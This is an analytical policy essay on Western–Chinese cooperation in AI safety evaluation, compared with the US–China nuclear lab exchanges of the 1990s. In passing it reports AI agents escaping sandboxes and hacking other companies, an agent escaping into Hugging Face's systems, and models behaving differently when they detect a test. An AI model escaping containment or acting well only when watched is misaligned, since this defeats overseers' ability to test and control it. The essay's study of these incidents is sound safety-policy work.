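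Shared infrastructure and evaluations worried Bucknall and colleagues more. A computing cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a harmful model. Evaluations seldom improve AI directly, but many depend on elicitation, getting the best possible performance out of a model. Elicitation techniques work equally well for someone who wants to use that performance. Telling a model to "think step by step", for instance, raised scores on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their models. A good test of a dangerous skill also helps anyone trying to develop that skill measure their progress. Even so, Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperating in either area.

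Bucknall and colleagues' conclusion about protocols is convincing, but nearly true by definition. The bigger danger with protocols is political. The paper notes that China has required foreign companies operating there to follow telecoms standards that Chinese interests had largely pushed through a UN agency, though it considers such misuse exceptional. The conclusion about verification is less convincing, because many of the methods are immature and some of the most useful would involve inspecting chips or data centres, which both governments guard closely.

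The four areas are also too broad to guide a decision about a particular project. Inspect, the British test software, counts as infrastructure, but anyone can download it, so sharing it gives nothing away. Evaluations range from tests for biased answers, which reveal almost nothing sensitive, to tests of hacking skill, which may reveal a great deal.

### Later work on the same question

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of scientists in Singapore in April 2025, takes a similar view of evaluations. It describes some research on dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but says that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

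A year later the organisers held a second meeting, which produced a bolder document. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), citing the 2025 paper, lists risk evaluations, verification and risk-management standards among the subjects on which competitors can cooperate with little to lose. Bucknall and colleagues had put evaluations among the harder subjects for cooperation. The change seems to reflect urgency more than new evidence that sharing is safe. By 2026 several developers could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help with biological weapons, and Casper and colleagues think better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within months. The 2026 document is not independent support for the 2025 paper, because Bucknall, Mindermann and Bengio worked on both.

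James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, supports Bucknall and colleagues' conclusion about protocols, though he was considering what the two governments could agree on rather than what might leak. China Daily reports that he rejected arms control as a model for AI talks, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data, and thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

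In a small poll for Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, published in September 2026, seven former American officials and six people from AI safety and unofficial dialogues scored 12 topics for feasibility and value. Biosecurity controls on models and the risk that models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons had among the highest combined scores. The 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues treats this subject as one of the most sensitive. These views can both be right, because Washington and Beijing each want to keep such weapons from terrorists, which makes the subject worth discussing, but they also have good reason to keep the details to themselves.

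The former officials were more pessimistic than the others. They gave better than even odds of a productive dialogue to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Kimmel, a former diplomat, found most respondents through personal contacts, so the poll is a rough guide to what experienced people think.

### How safety research can help a rival

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that also made AI more useful. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. This makes the model more likely to do what people want, which reduces some risks and makes the model a much better product. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, point out that a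 rival who learned such a technique could also use it to improve military systems. They also think that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, contributed to later methods for handling longer texts.

Control over a model's behaviour is also useful to censors. *Position* (2026) claims in its subtitle that alignment researchers, who try to make AI follow intended goals and values, are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. A method that teaches a model to refuse questions about nerve gas can also teach it to refuse questions about Taiwan. The paper does not call for an end to alignment research, because badly aligned models can hurt people too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes a related argument about catastrophes and recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of how someone could misuse the method. A joint project could do this with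 very little extra work. But Chinese developers already know how to make their models avoid political subjects, so one more joint paper would probably add little to their ability to censor.

Tests can help a rival by revealing what a country's AI can and cannot do. Guest and Williams call this "unintended capabilities disclosure" when it happens against a government's wishes. If researchers revealed that the AI systems running their country's infrastructure were easy to disrupt, a rival would know where to attack. Guest and Williams also note that formal models give conflicting results on whether more disclosure would make countries race harder to build AI.

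Both sides disclose information when they work together on safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value safety talks for what Washington can learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official might well cite this as a reason to say less.

Some tests also contain hazardous knowledge. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator needs questions about the subject and an answer key. The answers are usually more dangerous than the questions, and both are more dangerous than the final score.

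### What a military link adds

A partner's military link matters mainly when joint work gives the partner knowledge it could not get elsewhere. Researchers described reinforcement learning from human feedback in a public paper in 2017, so the PLA can use the method without any Western scientist visiting the Institute of Automation. Most safety research is public too, because scientists want to publish it. Joint work could also advance AI everywhere, but the military link makes little difference to that risk, since everyone can use a published advance.

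Practical skill is harder to learn from a paper than from working together. Bucknall and colleagues show that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. Much know-how has therefore probably already passed between China and the United States. Still, a laboratory with PLA contracts can readily put anything it learns about making AI reliable to military use, so a long joint project with such a laboratory deserves more caution than a joint paper.

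An institute's military ties matter most for secrets that nobody would publish, such as the weak points of a country's networks. These are most useful to an organisation that might attack the networks, and an institute with military clients would know whom to tell. A civilian institute in China is only somewhat safer, because the intelligence agencies can demand what it holds. Such details are therefore best kept out of any exchange with a Chinese institute, whatever its military record.

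Military or intelligence ties also give a partner more motive, and probably more skill, to tamper with shared software. Publishing the code lets outsiders look for backdoors, and each side can run the software on a separate computer that holds nothing valuable.

### Comparing tests for biological misuse

Britain's AI Security Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory have each tested models for biological misuse. They have announced no plan to compare their testing methods, but if they decided to, they could begin by sharing very little and go further only if the results justified it.

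The institutes would start by comparing their test protocols, which cover the version of the model tested, what tools it has, how many attempts it gets, who marks the answers and what result counts as alarming. This would show them whether their results are comparable. They would not be comparable if, for example, the British tested an agent with web access and the Chinese tested a plain chatbot. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, concludes that safety checks on a chat interface do not carry over to the same model once it has tools.

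The most sensitive part of a protocol is the elicitation technique. Casper and colleagues want evaluation reports to describe it because results depend heavily on it, so keeping it secret would weaken the science. As a reasonable compromise, each institute could say what kind of technique it uses and leave out the instructions. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information into what the British and American institutes should share with the international network by default, share case by case, or normally withhold. Evaluation standards and test software fall into the default group. That advice concerns a network of mostly friendly countries, and China calls for more care. But the institutes could publish a protocol that names the kind of technique without the instructions, and the partner's military links would then hardly matter.

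Next, the two institutes could exchange scores. They would learn most by testing the same models, preferably ones that anyone can download, so that differences in scores came from the tests. Some differences would still be due to chance. If each institute used its own 200 questions and the model got about half of them right, the standard error of each score would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, so a gap of nearly 10 points could be due to chance, and scores of 48 and 55 per cent would not show that one test was harder.

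As a safeguard, the institutes could report scores in broad bands, such as 40 to 60 per cent. The scores are so noisy that this would lose hardly any real information.

Scores on public models reveal little, since the PLA can download and test the models itself. Scores on an unreleased model are much more sensitive because they show a rival how far its developer has progressed. A detailed breakdown could also show a malicious group where AI would help it most. Thurnherr would therefore decide case by case whether to share such results after a model's release. Before release, Thurnherr would normally withhold them even from the network, though an institute might still share them with a trusted ally. Developers could also stop giving the British institute access if it passed their results to a competitor's country.

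If the scores differed by more than chance, the institutes would want to see each other's questions. Neither could tell from the scores alone whether one set was easier, a translator had changed the meaning of a question, or an answer key was wrong.

Sharing test questions is much riskier than sharing scores. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who test how AI assists weapons development, or who publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. And if a developer trained a model on the questions, the institute that wrote them would need a new test.

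Researchers often avoid much of this by using what the report calls "benign proxy tasks", which measure how much a model helps with similar but safe procedures, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. These tests are less direct, because a model that helps with a medicine may refuse or fail at the dangerous equivalent. Researchers can also filter test material. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a benchmark of hazardous knowledge whose makers removed sensitive content before releasing it.

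The institutes could also share a small sample of test questions. Biosecurity specialists would first clear the questions that were safe to show, and the partner would then choose ten of those at random. Each institute could publish a hash of every question beforehand to prove that the ten came from the real test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the file also includes some random text, in practice nobody can work out its contents from the hash. The institutes would retire the ten questions afterwards.

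A military link looks most alarming at this step, because the partner could not get the sensitive, unpublished questions elsewhere. But a state with large biological laboratories of its own would probably learn little biology from questions about whether a model can help a beginner. It might learn more from seeing which threats the British take most seriously. The worst outcome would be a leak to terrorists, and the chance of that depends on how well the partner protects its files, which has little to do with its military contracts.

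Keeping the whole subject secret would be a mistake. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) supports controls on exceptionally dangerous procedural information but warns that excessive secrecy can obstruct international cooperation and independent safety research. On that view, the institutes should withhold answer keys and laboratory procedures but keep discussing how they write and mark their tests.

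The last step would be to give each institute access to the other country's unreleased models. Each could then run its own private tests instead of taking a developer's safety claims on trust. But this access can leak more than any other part of the exchange. A partner could collect a model's answers and train a copy on them, as American agencies accused Chinese companies of doing in September 2026, and a partner given the weights would have the model itself. The tester also risks revealing its test questions, because whoever runs the model can usually read them.

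Double-blind testing would protect both sides by running the model in a secure computing environment where the tester cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the questions. Casper and colleagues say that methods for building such environments exist, but that organisations have been slow to use them and much of the engineering remains to be done. Some models also change their behaviour when they detect a test, so if the environment looked very different from ordinary use, a model might behave well only for that reason.

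Britain would also give more access than it received unless the Shanghai laboratory offered Chinese models that their developers had not yet released. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, so the British institute can already test them thoroughly without asking anyone, while the leading American models are closed. The British institute could not offer a company's unreleased model without that company's consent.

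### Standards, neutral hosts and outside testers

Double-blind testing needs someone to run the secure environment, and neither institute would want the other to do it. Singapore is the most obvious host because it works with both Western and Chinese institutes. Its second conference on AI safety research, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 people from 13 countries. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan of Tsinghua were on the steering committee for the resulting document, and the contributors included staff from CAICT, Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office.

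The contributors also include someone from Huawei but nobody from BAAI, though both are on the US Entity List. Being listed evidently did not keep Huawei out, so BAAI's listing may not explain its absence.

The conference dealt mostly with protocols. Besides research priorities, it produced ten principles for managing AI agents, including that an agent should have only the access its task requires and that people should be able to interrupt it. Casper and colleagues relate the principles to rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. The principles are the kind of shared standard that Bucknall and colleagues considered easier. Nothing public suggests that the participants exchanged private test questions.

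The best example to follow for joint testing is an exercise that the international network published in July 2025. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The testers looked at whether AI agents leak sensitive information, and at fraud and cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, which do not include China or the United States. The purpose was to bring the participants' methods closer together, which requires far less disclosure than testing each other's secret models. Chinese and Western institutes could try the same, starting with fraud, where the questions are much less dangerous than in biology.

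Rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models. Arranging such tests is thus possible but not easy, even for two American companies that answer to the same courts. An agreement between a British and a Chinese institute to test unreleased models would be much harder to reach.

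An independent tester could hold both institutes' questions, run them on both countries' models and return only broad bands of results. This would protect the institutes from each other, but the tester would become an attractive target for spies, and both sides would have to trust its staff. Sharing controlled American material with a listed partner would still require a licence, even if the computers were in Singapore.

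The institutes could also exchange work on sandboxes, the closed environments in which testers run AI agents. At the Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan asked how to build sandboxes that will contain the models. Kimmel notes that agents had recently escaped one and hacked other companies. Both countries need better sandboxes, and researchers can work on them without discussing biology. They would have to withhold any unrepaired weakness in their own systems, but they could publish the general design.

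## Earlier scientific exchanges with rival weapons institutes

Joint AI testing with China has hardly begun, but Western scientists have dealt with rival countries' nuclear weapons designers since the 1950s. They knew their counterparts designed weapons, so nobody had to work out whether a partner was military. The record of these exchanges includes what each side agreed to share, what leaked, and how one programme collapsed over accusations of theft.

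### Pugwash

In 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Many participants in the Pugwash conferences that followed had designed weapons or advised their governments, but they came as individuals, kept the discussions private and were expected not to reveal secrets. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend, so Western physicists could not be sure that a Soviet colleague was giving his own opinion, and what they told him would probably be reported to Moscow.

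Governments sometimes took up the scientists' ideas. In 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to check for underground nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, adopted the idea that December, but the two governments could not agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. In 1964 two Americans argued at a Pugwash conference in India that defences against missiles would only drive both sides to build more missiles. The Soviet participants disagreed, yet in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists part of the credit in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). But missile defences were also expensive and did not work well, which may have been enough to persuade both governments.

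Staff of a US Senate subcommittee complained in 1961 that the Pugwash meetings served Soviet propaganda. The complaint had some merit, because Western participants freely criticised their own governments and Soviet participants rarely did. There is no publicly known case of weapons secrets leaking through the meetings.

### The American and Russian laboratories

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left its weapons institutes short of money and in charge of large stocks of poorly guarded plutonium and uranium. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) dates the American exchange with these institutes to Hecker's first visit in 1992, when he directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. The Americans wanted to prevent the theft of bomb material and keep weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad.

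The scientists started with unclassified physics, such as using explosives to generate electrical pulses for fusion research, and later worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. They dealt with each other as equals. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so presumably neither side had much to learn about basic warhead design.

The United States paid for better locks, sensors and records at dozens of Russian sites. Hecker, who helped run the programme, credits this aid with helping Russia avoid a "nuclear security nightmare", though nobody can count the thefts it prevented.

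The best-documented problem is where the money went. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed a related scheme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. It found that only 37 per cent of the money had reached their institutes and that some recipients were still working on Russian weapons. It also feared that some projects had unintentionally passed on defence-related information. No public account traces a loss of American warhead secrets to the laboratory exchange. But paying scientists to stay where they were also helped preserve the institutes that design Russia's weapons. Russia ended most of the security work after relations collapsed over its annexation of Crimea in 2014.

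### The exchange with China's warhead designers

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) designs China's nuclear warheads, mainly at Mianyang in Sichuan. Its scientists visited Los Alamos during the 1980s, and Americans visited China in return. Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, walked through the tunnels at China's nuclear test site and took rock samples home for the laboratory to analyse. Five more Americans toured the site in 1990. According to Hecker, three of them were associated with foreign intelligence analysis, so both sides were collecting information.

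The formal exchange began in 1994 at the State Department's request. China was still testing warheads, and Washington wanted it to sign a complete test ban and stop helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. The three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, worked with CAEP and the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy. Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's part of the programme, lists its aims in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* as technical help with arms control, lasting professional relationships, and ways to build trust without exposing secrets. Each country paid its own costs, so there was no problem of American money reaching foreign weapons scientists.

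Officials from the White House, the arms control agency and the State, Defense and Energy departments approved every topic in advance. They allowed work on protecting nuclear material, monitoring technology, verifying a test ban, atmospheric science and, later, export controls. Congress barred the Energy Department from funding cooperation with China on nuclear weapons, including work to make them safer.

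*The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) describes the precautions at Livermore. Counterintelligence officers checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, briefed American scientists before each trip and questioned them afterwards. American delegations travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and used English even if some members knew Chinese. Marco Di Capua, who wrote this part of the study, handled Chinese affairs at Livermore and was defending his own laboratory's work. The Chinese side was also cautious. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests refused to join a study of tremors from mining because the data might have helped outsiders estimate the size of past explosions.

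The main result was a demonstration near Beijing in July 1998 of sensors, alarms and accounting software for a vault of nuclear material. The laboratories also produced a guide to the subject in English and Chinese. The Commerce Department had put CAEP on the Entity List in June 1997, but the listing did not stop the exchange, which other departments wanted and supervised. In August 1997, 18 CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to a workshop on export controls, the same week China issued new rules on nuclear exports.

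The exchange deserves little credit for China's signature of the test ban in September 1996. The joint projects did not start until 1997, and a CAEP vice president had told Hecker in March 1994 that he was certain China would sign. Hecker believes that the cooperation as a whole, including later civilian work, greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he also writes that the Americans are not sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it.

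### The Cox Committee's charges

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee turned to the nuclear laboratories only in its last few months. Members of both parties approved its report unanimously, and the declassified version appeared in May 1999. Only 35 of its roughly 900 pages dealt with nuclear weapons. The committee said that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, including the W88, the most advanced, and now had design information "on a par with our own". According to Johnston and colleagues, the committee also presented the laboratory exchanges as a way for secrets to reach China, but gave no evidence.

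The main evidence for the suspected leak was a secret Chinese document from 1988 that contained details of the W88. An informant brought it to the CIA in 1995. The CIA believed that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, but why it would have done so remains unclear. *China*, a review for the Congressional Research Service (Kan, 2000), dates the suspected leak to between 1984 and 1988. The formal exchange began in 1994, so it cannot have been the source. The less formal visits of the 1980s took place during the suspected period, but nobody has publicly shown that the W88 information leaked through them.

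American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably accelerated its weapons programme. An independent panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed, but could not tell how much China owed to spying and how much to published work, contacts with foreign scientists or its own research. The panel warned of the dangers of contact between weapons specialists but also wanted the government to consider its benefits.

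The best-known suspect, Wen Ho Lee of Los Alamos, spent nine months in jail awaiting trial. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling nuclear information. The judge apologised to him, though Hecker still calls his security violations egregious.

Peter Lee, another American scientist, did give secrets to Chinese weapons scientists. He admitted that he had described classified work on using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions during a trip in 1985. In 1997 he lectured at CAEP's Beijing institute about using radar to track submarines, and did not report the lecture. According to his lawyer, he wanted to help Chinese colleagues and improve his own standing in China. Kan does not connect either trip to the formal exchange. But the case shows that a friendly scientist can give away secrets without thinking of himself as a spy, and a list of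 approved topics does little to prevent that. The president's intelligence advisers warned in 1999 that Chinese services had become very good at drawing out information in apparently innocent conversation.

The public record contains no evidence that the formal exchange leaked anything. Nicholas Rostow, the Cox Committee's former deputy staff director, replied to critics that the committee's important findings rested almost entirely on classified information. Outsiders cannot check that, just as they cannot check the evidence behind BAAI's listing.

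The exchange may also have done harm that none of these investigations measured. Hecker thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular weapons than about how Americans organised a weapons laboratory. CAEP later rebuilt itself on similar lines, with large experimental machines, supercomputers and a graduate school of more than 1,200 students. Hecker now considers it competitive in most of the technologies for maintaining warheads without testing them. He offers this as evidence of Chinese ability, but a critic could fairly take it as evidence that the visits helped a rival without anyone breaking a rule. But the visits were only one source of American knowledge. Many Chinese students attended American universities, and the United States widely published its approach to maintaining warheads.

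### After the exchange

China began cancelling joint activities in February 1999, and American officials and members of Congress discouraged further contact. When the Bush administration tried to revive the exchange a few years later, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The wording mattered to CAEP because the Cox report had humiliated its scientists at home, and even their relatives seemed to believe they had copied their bombs. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration sent the letter, and the weapons laboratories never resumed the exchange.

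Civilian cooperation between China and the United States lasted much longer. The two countries secured radioactive material near Olympic venues before the 2008 Beijing Games and opened a nuclear security training centre outside the city in 2016. CAEP researchers also kept meeting American academics at workshops organised by Stanford University. In July 2026, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, helped host unofficial talks at the training centre, even though rivalry between the governments had derailed their official work on nuclear security (NTI, 2026).

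Russian publications show that CAEP has also worked with Russia's weapons institutes since the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to warheads and very little on keeping nuclear material secure. When the US and Chinese governments ended their exchange, their joint security work stopped and the United States lost a rare view of CAEP, but CAEP kept its access to foreign weapons expertise.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

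American weapons scientists in the 1990s had clear rules about what they could not discuss, because their government owned the information and had classified it. Officials could approve five nuclear topics and forbid everything else. Much of what AI researchers know is public, and most of the rest belongs to companies. Governments have much less say over a company's unreleased models, and many AI researchers have never held a security clearance or had a counterintelligence briefing.

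AI also changes much faster than nuclear security. More than four years passed between the Chinese delegation's visit to the American laboratories in February 1994 and the demonstration near Beijing. That delay did little harm because methods for guarding plutonium change slowly, but an AI exchange that took as long to arrange would begin with plans for testing models that hardly anyone still used. Secrets about a particular model also lose value faster than secrets about a warhead. The W88 was still America's most advanced warhead more than ten years after the suspected leak.

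Theft, however, could be worse with AI than with nuclear weapons. A country that steals a warhead design still has to make the plutonium, build the weapon and find out whether it works. Johnston and colleagues report that American designers thought even stolen computer codes would not be enough to field a new warhead. Someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only computers to run it. The clean record of the Chinese nuclear exchange is therefore no reason to be less careful about sharing weights.

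Choosing topics by what they would reveal also works well for AI exchanges. The Americans assumed that CAEP would pass on whatever it learned, so they picked subjects where this would do little harm. A government could assume the same of Shanghai AI Laboratory without first settling how close the laboratory is to the military. The Peter Lee case suggests that the government should also brief its scientists before they travel. This matters more in AI, where so few scientists are used to keeping secrets.

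Careful rules did not protect the nuclear exchange from political attack. Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objected that the Cox Committee had not weighed the drawbacks of scientific contact against its benefits. But the Jeremiah panel was still asking the government for such an assessment in April 1999, when the programme was already collapsing. The organisers of an AI exchange would do better to publish what they share, and what they receive in return, before anyone accuses them of giving away secrets. They would also be wise to keep academic and official channels separate, since the Stanford workshops continued after the laboratory exchange had ended.

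A partner may not be interested in the safest subject for an exchange. Hecker learned in 2004 that only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material security and related matters, and that its leaders were much more interested in fundamental physics. This may be less of a problem in AI, because several of the Chinese institutes already do safety research.

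## Does engagement reduce risk or lend legitimacy?

People still disagree about whether the exchange with China on nuclear issues was worthwhile, and the dispute over AI is similar. Supporters of engagement think contact with Chinese institutes lowers the chance of a catastrophe, while opponents think it lends legitimacy to bodies with military ties. Both could be right, since the same meeting can make an AI accident less likely and help an institute gain funding and prestige.

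### The case for engagement

Supporters usually make this argument in pieces. Put together, it is:

1. Some AI dangers cross borders, so an accident or misuse in China could hurt people elsewhere.
2. Institutes close to the Chinese state can carry warnings and safety methods to the people who make decisions.
3. Talks show Washington what Beijing knows and fears.
4. Exclusion weakens the people in China who argue for safety.
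5. Foreigners can get these benefits without giving away anything dangerous.
6. Therefore foreign governments and scientists should engage with the institutes.

Supporters of engagement tend to leave out the claim that it reveals no sensitive information. That claim is true for some subjects but not others, since discussing incident reports reveals far less than sharing a set of biology questions.

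### Dangers that cross borders

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, writes in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without discussing the risks. Chinese experts close to the government say much the same. The Economist's 2026 article *MAD problem* reports that Xue Lan told an audience at the US Capitol in late April that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe."

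The danger is clearly shared, since a pathogen made with the help of a Chinese model would not stay in China. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, adds that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack and retaliate. She also cites a case in which an OpenAI agent escaped into Hugging Face's systems during testing and an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain it. Z.ai is the newer name of Zhipu, which is on the US Entity List. This example supports her case less well, because anyone can download the model, and the defenders did not need a dialogue with Zhipu to use it.

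A shared danger also doesn't prove that contact makes Chinese AI safer. The best reason for doubt, given in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), is that better safeguards can encourage people to use a dangerous technology more boldly. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did not share the technology with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. China's army might likewise give AI more control if it trusted it more. RAND still favours some contact now, because cooperation with the Soviet Union went well between experts who already knew each other, and the lack of earlier contact made it harder to cooperate with China and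 Pakistan.

The most convincing evidence for engagement would be a Chinese developer that adopted a specific test after an exchange and then held back a model because of the result. So far, ideas have spread more than practices. Chinese companies signed their own voluntary safety commitments seven months after international companies signed a similar set in Seoul, and Singer and colleagues treat this as an example of China adopting foreign ideas. But a column on Jewish World Review cites a Concordia AI count in which only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year. If that number stays the same after several more years of meetings, it will be hard to argue that engagement changes what developers do.

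### Carrying warnings to leaders

In both countries, the people who best understand advanced AI mostly work in companies and universities, while officials have the power to act. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap". State-backed institutes can narrow it in China because their directors know both groups. In July 2026 Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World AI Conference to safety, and called for early warning systems and permanent human control over AI. Scientists at these institutes had been calling for similar measures for years, often in joint statements with foreigners.

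A warning can also fail to reach China's top leaders. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that The Economist named the science minister, Yin Hejun, among the leading Chinese opponents of restraint. His ministry helps to fund BAAI. A BAAI scientist might well soften a warning before sending it to the ministry, or find that the ministry did not pass it on.

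It is hard to tell from Xi's words whether the institutes influenced him, because a science ministry document had already said in 2021 that AI should always be under human control, before most of the meetings with foreigners took place. A more distinctive idea would be easier to trace. If scientists who had signed a joint statement about a specific capability threshold briefed officials, and a Chinese regulation soon afterwards required developers to stop at that threshold, the institutes would deserve some credit. They would probably deserve little if Chinese rules continued to repeat only general phrases.

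### What Washington learns from talks

Some former American officials support talks for a more self-interested reason. Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chow reports that Chu told an Asia Society event in July 2026 that dialogue lets Americans see where China is going with AI, how it is getting there and what has failed. Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

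*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Matt Sheehan, 2026) makes a more cooperative version of the argument. Sheehan thinks that if each government knows nothing about the other's safeguards, it will assume that the other has none and is racing recklessly. He does not expect either side to trust the other, and an American cannot take a Chinese official's word that China is testing for some danger. But a long conversation often reveals whether the official has thought seriously about the danger, which helps the American predict what China might do.

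Chu and Sheehan want different things from the same meeting. Sheehan's approach depends on both sides saying a fair amount, but Chu's gives the Chinese side a good reason to say little.

Americans can arguably learn most of this by reading, since Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its test results with the models named, and Chinese standards are public. A meeting also lets them ask follow-up questions and get some sense of which lines in an official document anyone believes, but only if people who know the tests attend.

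Governments could test how much intelligence value the talks have. Before each round, the Americans who attend could write down what they expect China to do in the next year, such as which risks its next safety standard will cover. Analysts who had seen only public documents would do the same. If the participants' predictions were no more accurate, the talks would have little intelligence value, whatever their other merits. Nobody has published such a comparison.

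### Chinese safety advocates

Singer and colleagues provide most of the evidence that foreign contact helps safety advocates inside China. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, prominent Chinese scientists signed an open letter with Western colleagues in Oxford, and the Bletchley summit followed in November. According to Singer and colleagues, taking part alongside foreign counterparts made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in China, though still a less important one than economic growth. This is plausible, because officials are more likely to take a scientist's warning seriously if the scientist can point out that Britain and the United States have both set up institutes to study the same danger.

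Foreigners did not create the fear, however. Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements from both countries in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. In one from 2020, Fang Binxing, who created Peng Cheng Laboratory's cyber range, wrote that machines which defended their "right to survive" could bring disaster for humanity. Fang also favours using AI in cyberattacks, so a person can fear AI and still want it as a weapon. Wasil and Durgin searched for expressions of concern, so their collection does not show how common such views were.

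It is harder to say whether exclusion would set the Chinese advocates back. Washington lost interest in AI safety in 2025, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* traces that retreat from the Paris summit in February to December, when the international network of safety institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name. The advocates do not seem to have lost ground, which suggests they did not depend on American enthusiasm. China's ambassador in Washington compared AI to Pandora's box in March, and the Politburo held its study session on AI in April. But Singapore, Bengio and Hinton all kept in touch with Chinese institutes that year, so the events of 2025 are weak evidence of what complete exclusion would do.

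If the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, as Singer and colleagues think, officials may stop supporting the advocates when the invitations stop. An opponent of engagement could conclude from the same motive that the advocates are there to get China into those discussions and have little power at home.

BAAI's listing offers a way to test whether exclusion does the damage that supporters of engagement fear. Their fear would seem justified if foreigners stayed away from BAAI after March 2025 and its safety researchers then lost money or posts while those in Shanghai gained them. It would look exaggerated if BAAI's safety work carried on much as before. Testimony from the scientists would be weaker evidence, because people who enjoy international meetings have an interest in calling them vital.

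### The case against engagement

The opposing argument is:

1. Working with foreigners gives the institutes prestige and access to expertise, and some of the institutes serve the armed forces or the police.
2. Beijing uses the prestige to support its claim to lead the world in AI governance.
3. Foreigners mistake Chinese talk about safety for restraint and lower their guard.
4. Contact with listed bodies weakens the warning that the listings send.
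5. Engagement has not changed China's behaviour enough to make up for these costs.
6. Therefore foreigners should withhold it until China earns it.

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, made the bluntest version of this case in *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, March 2024). They expect Beijing to offer cooperation on AI safety in exchange for American technology, break its promises and ask for more. They base this on China's record. In 2006 the American company Westinghouse became central to China's nuclear energy programme, and over the next decade bodies tied to the Chinese government stole its designs. By 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They add that China voted for sanctions on North Korea and then helped it evade them, and made climate pledges while building coal plants.

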